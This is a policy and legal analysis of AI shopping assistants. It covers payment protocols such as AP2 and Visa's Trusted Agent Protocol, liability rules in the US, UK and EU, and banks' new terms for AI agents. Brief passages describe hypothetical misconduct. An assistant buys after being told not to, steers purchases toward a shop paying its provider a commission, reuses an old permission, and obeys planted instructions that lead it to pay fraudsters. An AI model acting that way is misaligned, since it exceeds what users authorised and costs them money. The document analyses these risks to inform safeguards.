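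Even this simple order is ambiguous, so the assistant should ask at the start whether the user's $30 limit includes delivery. The ceiling applies to the whole payment, and version 0.2 defines no limit on the price of a single item. If the filter drops to $27 but delivery costs $6, the total is $33 and the wallet company refuses to pay.

A standing order also has to stay valid until the price falls. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the assistant finish the task, and the instructions in its examples last an hour. An assistant watching a price might need an instruction that lasts months, and by then the user may no longer want the filter. The documentation recommends giving users a way to manage their active instructions, but this only helps users who remember that they have an active instruction.

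This order's one-filter limit is weaker than its price ceiling because it depends partly on the assistant's own software, which must not reuse the open instruction without a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed. AP2 allows payment companies to reject overlapping orders but does not require it. If they don't, a faulty assistant could buy a filter from each of two permitted shops and spend up to $59.98. The limit would be more dependable if the wallet company had to count purchases.

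After the sale, several companies hold parts of the evidence:

| Record | Who signs it | Who may be able to produce it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase instructions | User or provider (open), assistant (closed) | Provider, merchant | Which filter and shops the user approved, and what the assistant ordered |
| Payment instructions | User or provider (open), assistant (closed) | Provider, wallet company, card network, payment processor | The approved ceiling and the amount |
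| Basket | Merchant | Whoever has the purchase instructions | The product and price that the merchant offered |
| Receipts | Merchant, payment processor | Whoever has the matching instructions | Whether each accepted the order |

To settle a dispute, an investigator verifies the signatures, recalculates the hashes and confirms that the receipts match the instructions. If the merchant sent a different filter from the one in its signed basket, the investigator should be able to use these records to resolve the dispute quickly.

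### Identifying the assistant to the merchant

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to help merchants tell legitimate assistants from malicious bots. Visa developed it with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and introduced it in October 2025. An assistant that Visa has approved signs each request it makes to a merchant's website. The merchant, or a company that runs its web infrastructure, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved assistants, as VentureBeat explains.

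According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a valid signature shows that a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* adds that requests are time-based and that nobody can copy an old one and use it again.

The assistant can also tell the merchant whether the customer already has an account there, and can pass on payment details. Visa defines another item, "Agent Intent", as telling the merchant that a trusted assistant wants to look at or buy a specific product. It describes what the assistant is doing on the site, which may not be what the user wanted.

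FBT Gibbons writes that the protocol also rejects purchases that exceed the user's limits. Neither Visa's launch announcement nor its developer overview mentions such a check. Visa can also restrict spending through payment tokens, as it planned to do in its agreement with OpenAI, and the limits seem more likely to be enforced there. FBT Gibbons also reports that since April 2026 Visa's rules have expressly required identity verification and a payment token for purchases by assistants.

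A merchant could therefore use Visa's protocol to recognise the assistant and AP2 to check what it may buy. In the filter example, the shop could tell from Visa's signature that an approved assistant had placed the order, but not that the user wanted to wait until the price fell below $30.

### What a signed instruction proves

| What others can check | Agentic Commerce Protocol token | Agent Payments Protocol | Trusted Agent Protocol |
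|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The provider requesting the token | The assistant's key, named in the user's instruction | An assistant on Visa's registry |
| Merchant | One merchant | Shops the user approved | No limit |
| Amount | Maximum for one checkout | Ceiling per payment and total budget | No limit |
| Products | No separate limit | Products the user approved | No limit |
| Text the user approved | No | Yes | No |
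| Whether that text matches what the user wanted | No | No | No |

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, lists the facts that fraud systems, regulators and people settling disputes need: what the user authorised, what the assistant could do, and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. Signed instructions can answer these questions about authority well, but questions about intent are harder. AP2 says the limits let others verify that a purchase will "match the User's intent", but this is true only if the limits describe that intent correctly.

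The assistant writes those limits. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a consumer who asks for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. AP2's ceiling would block a purchase at that price. But if the assistant had put the wrong product number in the instruction and the user had approved it, the merchant would check the order against that number and accept it. If the order repeated monthly, the user could receive the wrong filter twelve times in a year.

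The user can catch the error only on the approval screen, where Yan's participants often let unrequested purchases through. The signed record would then count against the user, because it would show a fingerprint and the wrong product number. The instructions have no field for the user's original request, which an investigator would need to tell whether the assistant misread it or the user changed their mind.

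The "user's" signature may come from the provider. The protocol allows two arrangements. In one, a separate organisation, such as a bank, issues the user a digital credential that produces a signature when the user approves. In the other, the provider gets the user's approval on its own screen and then signs with its own key. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, and a merchant that trusts the provider can rely on it. But if the user says the screen showed something different from what was signed, the main evidence is a document that the provider signed.

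Signed instructions also do little to show whether the assistant chose well. Suppose the user permits two shops, and one sells the filter for $24 while the other charges $29 and pays the assistant's provider a commission. The assistant can pick the second shop and pass every check. The user loses only $5 because the limits are narrow. If the user instead gives standing permission to arrange a holiday for up to $5,000, disloyal or careless choices could waste far more without breaking a limit. Narrow limits protect the user better, but they require the user to make more of the decisions.

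*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, similarly concludes that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information it was based on.

Mastercard and Google have developed a companion standard, Verifiable Intent, which lets card issuers, networks and merchants check what the user approved without relying on the provider's logs. Mastercard says the design should also work with other companies' wallets and payment networks, which would make the evidence easier to use. Despite its name, Verifiable Intent too records the limits that the user approved.

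### Tracing a purchase and preventing one

Critics have also asked whether such records can prevent an unapproved purchase or only help people investigate it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an assistant, "Find me a shirt for less than $30, but do not buy it." The assistant buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task the user set.

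Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, explains how this could happen. The user may have connected the assistant to the shop weeks earlier, and that connection still permits checkout. The shop sees valid access and sends the shirt, because only the provider knows that the user had asked the assistant only to look today.

Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request and turn it into rules that other companies can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve these rules, and the provider would sign them. Every request would carry the task's reference number, so that the companies' records could be matched later. Before completing a sale, the shop would check the order against the rules and refuse it if they forbade buying. The user would then get a plain-language receipt showing that the assistant had tried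 to buy something and why the shop had blocked it.

The article's headline says Google is "no help" when an assistant buys something the user did not approve. This is harsher than the article itself, which says AP2 meets some of the requirements. The headline is also wrong about version 0.2 of AP2, which already requires the merchant to check the order against every limit in the purchase instruction before completing the sale. A user who asked the assistant only to find a shirt would not have signed an instruction to buy one, so a merchant following the protocol would have to refuse the order.

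In the documentation's discussion of threats, the designers accept that a planted instruction may lead an assistant to make a poor choice, but argue that the checks keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". This answers the broader worry well for the filter, where the user can lose little more than the price of a filter or two, but it is less reassuring for the $5,000 holiday.

Luitel's proposal could still help catch an assistant using an old permission for a new task. Suppose the user approved a standing order last week for a particular shirt at under $30, and today asks the assistant only to look for shirts. The old instruction is still valid, and AP2 lets the assistant choose which instruction applies to a basket. The assistant could use last week's permission to buy the shirt today, and the merchant would see nothing wrong. A task reference could reveal the mismatch, provided that ordinary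 software, not the language model, attached it.

The criticism also applies to every shop that does not use AP2, since a saved card still works there without a signed instruction. AP2 is an optional extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format for shopping through assistants, and is active only when both the merchant and the assistant's platform support it. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test in August 2026, so they built their own.

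AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep the records or how an investigator can obtain them. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed services that would fill part of this gap by letting companies involved in a payment register what the customer authorised and retrieve it before, during or after the transaction. Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require assistants acting for users to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require records that connect one company's systems to another's.

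All three designs concern shopping and payment. AP2's documentation says others could extend its method to other kinds of action, but insurers do not currently ask for signed instructions on their web forms. An assistant with a spending limit of zero could still submit such a form with a false answer about sprinklers.

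## Who is bound and who pays under present rules

A user asks an assistant to buy a replacement heating filter, which normally costs $30. The assistant orders a different model for $60, and the shop sends the model it ordered. FBT Gibbons uses a case like this to show a gap in US payment law. The case is also a good test of other rules because the shop made no mistake and nobody stole a card.

Contract law determines whether the user owes the shop $60, while payment law determines whether the user's bank must return the money. A user with no claim against the bank may still be able to send the filter back, and a user whose bank reverses the payment may still owe the shop.

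### Why software is not a legal agent

Agency law helps establish what a user has authorised, but that does not make an assistant a legal agent. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for US retail banks, quotes the American Law Institute's definition, under which agency arises when one person agrees that another person shall act for them and the other consents. A program cannot consent, pay damages or appear in court. The Institute's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

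Treating the assistant as an instrument can leave the user worse off. Someone who employs a human buyer is generally not bound by purchases outside the buyer's authority, unless they led the shop to believe the buyer had that authority. An instrument has no authority to exceed, so the user loses this protection. A customer who orders the wrong filter by a slip of the finger is still responsible for the order, and a court that sees the assistant as an instrument would probably treat the $60 order the same way.

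The user may also lose the loyalty that a human agent owes. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of a homebuyer's agent whom someone else pays. The agent must tell the buyer, and in most US states needs the buyer's consent to continue. The company behind an assistant could owe its users a similar duty, but the law is unclear about when. At a symposium the association held in 2025, lawyers, bankers and consumer advocates were still debating whether agency principles apply to software.

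### How programs make contracts

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 14 allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The statute defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. This definition covers both the shop's checkout software and the assistant that bought the filter, but it does not make either program the kind of agent that owes duties.

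Section 14 therefore prevents the user from escaping the contract merely because no human looked at the order. Section 9 separately links the order to the user by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters say in their comments that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, because whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results.

The drafters had much simpler programs in mind. They foresaw that software might one day act on its own initiative, and left it to the courts to adapt. A user whose assistant obeyed a planted instruction could argue that the resulting order was the attacker's act. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, leaves room for that argument because it protects a contract made through an electronic agent only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The argument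 is much weaker for the filter buyer, who has no attacker to blame.

### Whether the error rule helps

Section 10 of UETA covers mistakes, but it was written for people dealing with other people's machines. Suppose a customer types 11 instead of 1 and the website takes the order without showing a confirmation page. The customer can cancel the order if they promptly tell the shop, return the goods as the shop reasonably asks, and have not used or benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

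The rule applies to an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. In the filter case, the user's own assistant made the error, not the user. A lawyer for the user could reply that if the assistant's order counts as the user's act, its error should count as the user's error. That seems a fair point, and courts may accept it.

The right to undo a mistaken order would rarely win the case, because it exists only if the shop's system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Almost every online checkout shows the basket and the total before the final button, so the assistant would usually have had that opportunity.

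Another part of section 10 may become more useful as signed instructions spread. If both sides have agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose the shop had agreed to check each basket against the product number in the user's signed instruction, but skipped the check. The user would then have a decent argument for cancelling, unless the instruction itself contained the wrong number, which the check would not have caught. It is also uncertain whether a court would treat an assistant's bad choice as the kind of error in transmission that section 10 covers.

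Where neither rule applies, the ordinary law of mistake does. A US court may release someone from a contract because of their own mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A shop that receives an order for one $60 filter has no reason to suspect a mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the problem more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another method. But the other party may not rely on the action if the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that they did not expect it.

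The model law suits assistants better than UETA's error rule because it applies whether the human or the program made the mistake. If the assistant had ordered 600 filters for a two-bedroom flat, the shop should have suspected an error and could not hold the user to the order under the model law. If the assistant mistakenly ordered one filter, the user would still be bound, because the order would look like an ordinary sale. Most of an assistant's wrong purchases are of this second kind. The model law also has no force until a country enacts it.

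The user therefore probably owes the $60 under any of these rules. United States law gives no general right to return goods bought online, so whether a user there can get the money back depends largely on the shop's returns policy.

### Paying by debit card in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect people whose money leaves their bank accounts electronically. A customer loses at most $50 from an unauthorised transfer if they report it within two days, and at most $500 if they report it within 60 days. After 60 days there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

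An unauthorised transfer is one that someone other than the customer starts without actual authority, and from which the customer gets no benefit. That definition by itself might cover the filter buyer's purchase, particularly if they had told the assistant to spend no more than $40. But it has an exception for anyone the customer has given an "access device", which can be a card or just a username and password. If that person goes beyond what the customer allowed, the customer bears the loss until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

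Congress and regulators had in mind cases like a nephew who borrows a debit card to buy milk and uses it to buy a television. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear whether the exception covers an assistant. Regulation E uses the word "person", which includes companies but not programs. A bank could argue that the customer gave access to the provider, which is a company, or that the assistant is just the customer's tool, so the customer started the payment. Under either argument, the filter buyer's transfer would not count as unauthorised. FBT Gibbons also concludes that the purchase probably counts as authorised, because the user authorised the assistant's access.

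Regulation E also requires the bank to correct some payments that the customer did authorise, such as a transfer for the wrong amount. A $60 payment for a basket that cost $60 is not such an error, and the regulation gives customers no right to dispute the goods themselves.

### Paying by credit card

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and again the card issuer must prove that the use was authorised. But Regulation Z sets a lower bar for authority. The cardholder has no protection if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on what the merchant could reasonably believe from the cardholder's conduct, so a limit that the merchant never heard about may not protect the cardholder.

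In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for about $89,000 in fuel that a pilot charged to its card for charter flights. The company had let the pilot use the card to buy fuel, but not for charter flights. The court reasoned that the fuel sellers saw someone who had the card with the company's permission and had no way of knowing about the restriction. A user who saves a card at a shop and gives an assistant the login has arguably done much the same. The comparison is imperfect because the assistant, unlike the pilot, is not a person who can hold authority.

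If the filter buyer paid by credit card, they may also be able to dispute the charge. Regulation Z allows this when a merchant did not deliver goods as agreed. If the assistant had ordered the right filter and the shop had sent the wrong one, the user could get the charge removed. Here the shop sent what the assistant ordered, so the dispute should fail. The user has a much better case if they can show that the page described the filter misleadingly, for example as fitting a heater it does not fit.

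Credit card users also have an advantage during a dispute, because they can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, whereas a debit card user's money has already left their account.

Visa, Mastercard and the other main networks go beyond both federal rules by promising cardholders no liability for unauthorised transactions and giving them additional chargeback rights. But this promise also depends on whether the transaction was authorised. Wells Fargo, for example, tells its debit and credit card customers that it will not hold them responsible for "promptly reported unauthorized card transactions". If the filter purchase counts as authorised, the promise does not cover it.

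### Paying in the United Kingdom

Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with their bank or other payment company. In practice, people consent by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint. A UK user who used a fingerprint to approve payment for the wrong filter has therefore authorised that payment, even if an AI system chose the filter and filled the basket.

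The result may be different if the assistant paid without asking. UK rules often require strong customer authentication, a check that normally combines two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. If the payment company did not carry out a required check, Coyle writes, it generally cannot show proper authentication and must refund the customer. This could give users an odd incentive not to review orders, since a user who never looked could end up better off than one who looked and missed the mistake. However, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against UK financial firms, has decided that giving someone unrestricted use of a card and PIN can count as authorising the payments that person makes.

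Such cases may be uncommon because the payment will often fail first. FBT Gibbons explains that the card industry's authentication system, EMV 3-D Secure, checks whether a purchase looks normal from signs such as typing rhythm and the computer's location. An assistant running in a data centre looks abnormal, so the system requires a one-time code or a fingerprint, which the assistant may be unable to supply. The payment then times out unless the user authorises it.

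Liability is harder to settle when a criminal deceives the assistant. UK banks have to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The scheme assumes that the criminal deceived a human. If a planted instruction persuades an assistant to pay a fraudster, the payment may be formally authorised even though the customer never judged whether to make it. Coyle warns that such losses could fall into a gap between payment law, consumer protection and product liability.

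### Sending the filter back in Europe

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive avoids most of these difficulties. A consumer who buys goods online from a business can withdraw from the contract within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery. The customer usually pays the return postage, which would be a few euros for the wrong filter.

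The right to withdraw works well here because nobody has to establish whose mistake the purchase was. The user does not need to produce the original instruction or the assistant's logs, or argue about whether the assistant had authority to buy. The right applies however the user paid. Since June 2026, shops that sell through a website or app must provide an online function for withdrawing, which an assistant could use as easily as it used the checkout. The United Kingdom has kept a similar 14-day right to cancel.

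The right of withdrawal does not cover many of the costlier mistakes. It excludes perishable food, goods made to order, and sealed goods that are unsuitable for return for hygiene reasons once opened. It also excludes hotel rooms and leisure activities booked for a particular date, and most of the directive's rules do not apply to passenger transport. The right would therefore not help the family in Wagman's example, with flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach, or someone booked into the wrong Saturday pottery class.

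### Paying with a stablecoin

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase has built a payment protocol called x402 that lets an assistant pay directly with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The shop's server responds to the assistant's request by asking for payment, the assistant returns a signed payment, and the sale completes within seconds without human involvement.

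FBT Gibbons points out that x402 gives nobody a right to reverse a payment. There is no card network, so there are no chargebacks, and the firm concludes that Regulation E's protection for unauthorised transfers does not apply either. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it an open question whether Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency. Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze tokens, but they mostly do so at the request of courts or the police, so this does not help a user dispute the purchase of a $60 filter. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, regulates issuers' reserves and token redemption but creates no comparable process for disputing a purchase.

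The user can still ask the shop for a refund, and an EU consumer can still withdraw from the purchase, but there is no longer a third party that could force the money back if the shop refuses or vanishes.

The assistant may also choose how to pay. Merchants pay card fees, which help fund the networks' protections. If a shop offers 2% off for paying in stablecoin, an assistant told to find the lowest price could take the offer. The user would save $1.20 on the filter but lose all chargeback rights. Few users would think to forbid this in advance.

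| How the user paid, or where | Is the wrong filter "unauthorised"? | What the user can probably recover |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Probably not, because the user gave the assistant access | Whatever the shop's returns policy allows |
| US credit card | Probably not, for a similar reason | The same, unless the shop misdescribed the filter |
| UK card | No, if the user approved the payment | The price, by cancelling within 14 days |
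| EU online purchase | Makes no difference to the right to withdraw | The price and standard delivery, less return postage |
| Stablecoin, US buyer | There is no process in which to claim it | Whatever the shop agrees to return |

### A purchase that was permitted but wrong

US payment rules sort disputed payments into authorised and unauthorised, which works when the person paying is either the cardholder or a thief. These categories fit poorly when an assistant pays, because the user may have given no permission to buy, set a limit that the assistant exceeded, given an instruction that it misread, or regretted the purchase.

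Under Regulation E's exception for shared access, a bank could treat all four cases as authorised. The user would then bear the loss when an assistant ignored an instruction not to buy, just as they would if they had changed their mind. Treating all four as unauthorised would be no better, because banks and shops would have to pay for purchases that users regretted, and for purchases that broke instructions the banks and shops never saw. Some customers would also use their assistants as an excuse to return anything.

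The card networks' technical categories have a similar flaw. Their rules distinguish payments that the cardholder starts, while present to prove their identity, from payments that the merchant starts later under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription. FBT Gibbons explains that a purchase an assistant makes under standing permission fits neither category, because the user is absent and the merchant has no earlier agreement to rely on if the assistant picked a shop where the user has never bought anything.

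A bank that receives a complaint about the filter therefore has to classify the complaint before applying any rule. FBT Gibbons advises banks to decide how they will classify such disputes before large numbers arrive, because the customer's rights, the bank's exposure and its duties to correct the problem all depend on the classification.

### Claims against the provider

The user might instead bring a claim against the company that supplied the assistant, which in the United States could be for a defective product or for negligence. Attendees at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would do so over a small purchase. A claim can easily cost more than $60, and most online services require customers to use private arbitration and give up class actions, the usual way to pool small losses.

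In the United Kingdom, Coyle expects most such errors to count as poor performance under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. The remedies are to repeat the work or reduce the price, but repeating a free assistant's work does not return the money it spent. A provider could also face a claim for misrepresentation if it says it chooses neutrally while its system favours products that earn it more.

The EU has extended strict product liability, which does not require proof of fault, to software, including AI systems. Member states had until December 2026 to put the change into national law. This liability covers harms such as injury and damaged property, but not money lost through a mistaken payment. A buyer might therefore have a claim if a filter caused a fire, but not if it simply cost too much.

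### Card network rules

Visa's rules require an identity check and a payment token for purchases by assistants. These requirements cover how a payment is made, not who bears the loss if it was a mistake. FBT Gibbons's account of the rules includes no clause making cardholders responsible for what their assistants buy, and reports of such a clause are unconfirmed. The public edition of the rules is incomplete because Visa leaves out proprietary material and some security details.

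Such a clause would affect cardholders only indirectly, because Visa's rules govern the banks that take part in its system. A cardholder's contract is with the bank that issued the card, so that contract is the one to check. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents in April 2026, and the company was handling them through separate product programmes.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, describes American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. That would cover the case that the other rules miss. How useful the protection is depends on its conditions, especially which assistants qualify and what counts as incorrect. American Express is in a better position than most banks to offer it because it is often both network and issuer, so it sees more of each transaction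 and does not need another company to agree.

### What the banks' terms provide

In autumn 2026 several large US banks told customers that they would be responsible for assistants that use their accounts. The change at Wells Fargo took effect on 24 November. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Customers are responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank reserves the right to block some tools. PYMNTS's headline the same day, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026), was blunter than the notice, in which "may" leaves the bank free to treat a request differently.

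The new November wording, which names AI tools, extends an older rule about people. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treats every transaction by someone the customer appoints as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", and makes the customer solely responsible for those transactions unless the law prohibits it. This nearly describes the case of the wrong filter, but the agreement defines such a representative as a person, so an assistant did not clearly fall under it.

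Citi's older *Terms & Conditions* reach a similar result by treating any access with valid codes as "duly authorized", whoever is using the system. Customers also agree not to let anyone else use the codes. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report of 18 November that Citi has since made customers who give outside AI tools access to their accounts responsible for what happens through that access, including what criminals do if the tool leaks the login or someone hacks it. This extra liability does not apply to Citi's own AI agents.

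PNC changed its terms on the day of that report, and Citizens emailed customers a similar warning. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced comparable policies in October. According to Inteligencia, the banks will not reverse payments that automated assistants start, even mistaken ones. PNC already had a stricter rule for Zelle, a service for sending money between US bank accounts. Under PNC's *Zelle Terms of Use*, customers may not "share your PNC Online Banking credentials with a third party" to use the service, except in cases such as legal guardianship or a power of attorney.

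These terms mainly concern assistants that log in to a bank account rather than those that pay a shop by card. Wells Fargo's agreement covers its online and mobile services. Under the May version, the separate credit card agreement generally prevails if the two conflict, except on online access. If an assistant buys the filter with a Wells Fargo credit card saved at the shop, Regulation Z and the card agreement probably matter more than the November notice. The notice applies directly if the assistant signs in to the bank and sends the seller $60.

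The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also invalidates any agreement that waives the rights it gives consumers, and the official commentary on Regulation E does not let a bank increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless. These rules may not help when an assistant buys the wrong thing, since the exception for shared access already suggests that the customer is liable. They could decide the outcome when an assistant is hacked, because the customer did not give the login to the criminal who stole it from the provider, and the resulting transfer therefore looks unauthorised in the ordinary sense. If Citi's clause is as broad as Inteligencia describes, the bank may have trouble enforcing it against a consumer whose money a hacker has taken.

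Citi could answer that everything done through the tool follows from the customer's choice to give it the login. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### The banks' reasons

The banks' best argument is that Regulation E makes them prove authorisation when they may lack the evidence. A bank may see what an assistant spent without seeing what its user authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). In the filter case, the evidence is in a chat that the bank cannot access. Panellists at a November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, which runs payment systems for US banks, discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated.

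Banks also fear that they will have to handle complaints about other companies' software. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of a customer who asks an AI assistant for five apples and receives five pounds. The customer complains to the assistant's provider and the shop, and then to the bank, which only processed the payment. If a fault in one popular assistant makes it order the wrong product for thousands of people, their banks could receive thousands of disputes in the same week, through a process designed for humans placing one order at a time.

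Security is the other concern. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. Fraud systems learn from how people behave, so they can mistake an assistant using the customer's real password for either the customer or a thief. Citi told TechCrunch that it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their credentials. FBT Gibbons adds that the companies supplying assistants are generally not subject to the rules that require banks to test and control their own models. Some banks have responded by trying to block outside assistants altogether.

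### Objections to the terms

These are good reasons for a bank not to pay for every mistaken purchase, but weaker reasons for making the customer pay for a hack. The customer cannot inspect the provider's security and is usually less able than either company to absorb the loss. Attendees at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium, who included the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, observed that consumers rarely read such contracts and have little power to change them. Switching banks also helps less when five or six of the largest adopt similar terms within two months.

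Citi's exemption for its own agents is also hard to justify solely by what the bank knows about them. Inteligencia objects that the same task now carries a different risk depending on whose software performs it. Citi has tested its own agents and can read their logs, which is relevant, but the exemption also gives customers a reason to choose its product over a competitor's, even if the competitor's is just as safe. Wells Fargo holds customers who let someone else use their accounts responsible for that person's actions, including those taken through the bank's own AI tools.

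*AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) reports a more general warning from experts interviewed by Scripps News, who say consumers need safeguards, limits and oversight as agents gain the power to move money. The banks' terms alone provide none of these. Knowing from the terms who will bear the loss may make customers more careful about sharing a password, but it doesn't make the assistant less likely to err.

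For now, the press mostly advises customers to protect themselves. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) sums up the banks' message as a request to stop giving AI agents financial details. Kiplinger suggests a separate current account with a small balance for the assistant. If that account holds $200 and has no overdraft or link to other accounts, the assistant can lose at most $200 from it, whatever the bank's terms.

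### California's examination

California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let AI agents use their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026) also describes regulators' interest in the issue. The examination does not establish that the banks' terms are unlawful, and customers remain bound by them while it continues.

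The word "unfairly" allows a broader inquiry than Regulation E does. A term could fit the federal definition of an authorised transfer and still be unfair, for instance if the bank hid it in a long update or applied it only to competitors' software. The hacking clause and Citi's exemption for its own agents seem most open to such a challenge, while a plain warning that customers are responsible for purchases they allowed an assistant to make seems least open to it.

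Federal regulators have been less active. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach. The Consumer Bankers Association had said in January that quick federal action was unlikely and that private rules agreed among banks, merchants and AI developers might serve instead. The terms banks issued that autumn are also private rules, but each bank set its own, and they place the loss on the customer.

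## Who ought to answer for a mistaken transaction

Under current US rules, the user probably pays for the wrong filter. Deciding whether the user should pay requires separating three questions that are easy to confuse: who caused the mistake, who is to blame for it, and who should bear the cost.

### Cause, blame and cost

Suppose a user asks for a filter that fits their heater, and the assistant buys one that doesn't. The assistant may have misread a product number, the shop may have listed the sizes confusingly, and the user may have forgotten to mention that they own two heaters. All three can contribute to the same wrong order.

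A person is to blame for a mistake only if they caused it by doing something they shouldn't have, and forgetting to mention a second heater hardly counts. People can also bear a cost without causing it or deserving blame, as an insurer does when it pays for storm damage to a roof.

The assistant cannot bear the cost. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that responsibility therefore has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform or some other legal party. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) mentions a proposal to give AI agents limited legal personhood, but somebody would still have to supply the money for any damages an agent owed.

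Many consumers would blame the provider. In March 2026 the research firm Forrester surveyed consumers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada about "answer engines" such as ChatGPT. It reports that 44% of those who "used an answer engine to create a task with a brand" and then "experienced an issue" said they "would hold the answer engine responsible", the most common answer. The respondents belonged to an online research community, so they may not be typical. "Responsible" could also mean any of the three things above, and someone who blames ChatGPT may want a refund or just a better product.

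### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some actions of learning machines, nobody can justly be held responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody has that control. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't.
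3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while in use, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has more information than its operator or would cost too much to watch.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be justly responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples involves a purely financial loss. A lift that learns from traffic in an office tower makes an executive wait on the 34th floor for half an hour and miss an important meeting. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer is not responsible, because it could not have predicted this.

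Suppose a user gives an assistant the right product number and it orders a different filter. The third premise fits imperfectly, since a provider usually decides when to retrain or replace the model. But the argument depends only on the order being unpredictable, and nobody at the provider could have predicted it. The fourth premise is weaker here, because checking a product number takes seconds and ordinary code can do it. Matthias's remark that nobody would need a diagnostic machine if an expert were available to check all its work therefore doesn't carry over to this case.

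The first premise can also be challenged, because people can control a risk without being able to predict each result. A restaurant that leaves fish out overnight cannot know which diner will fall ill, but it is still to blame. A provider can measure how often its assistant buys the wrong thing, then decide whether to release it, cap its spending or make it ask before buying. In Visa's test, about 23% of runs ended in a failed purchase. A company that released an assistant with that record would be knowingly taking a risk.

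Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but calls this "a different point". He also denies that statistics on how well most lifts perform can settle who is responsible for one failure. He seems right about blame for a single mistaken order. But users usually complain that the provider knew its product would make such mistakes, sold it anyway and took too little care to prevent them, and an error rate is good evidence for that.

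Users also choose to take the risk, but they usually know less about it. Someone who believes an assistant makes one mistake in 10,000 orders has not knowingly accepted a rate of one in 50.

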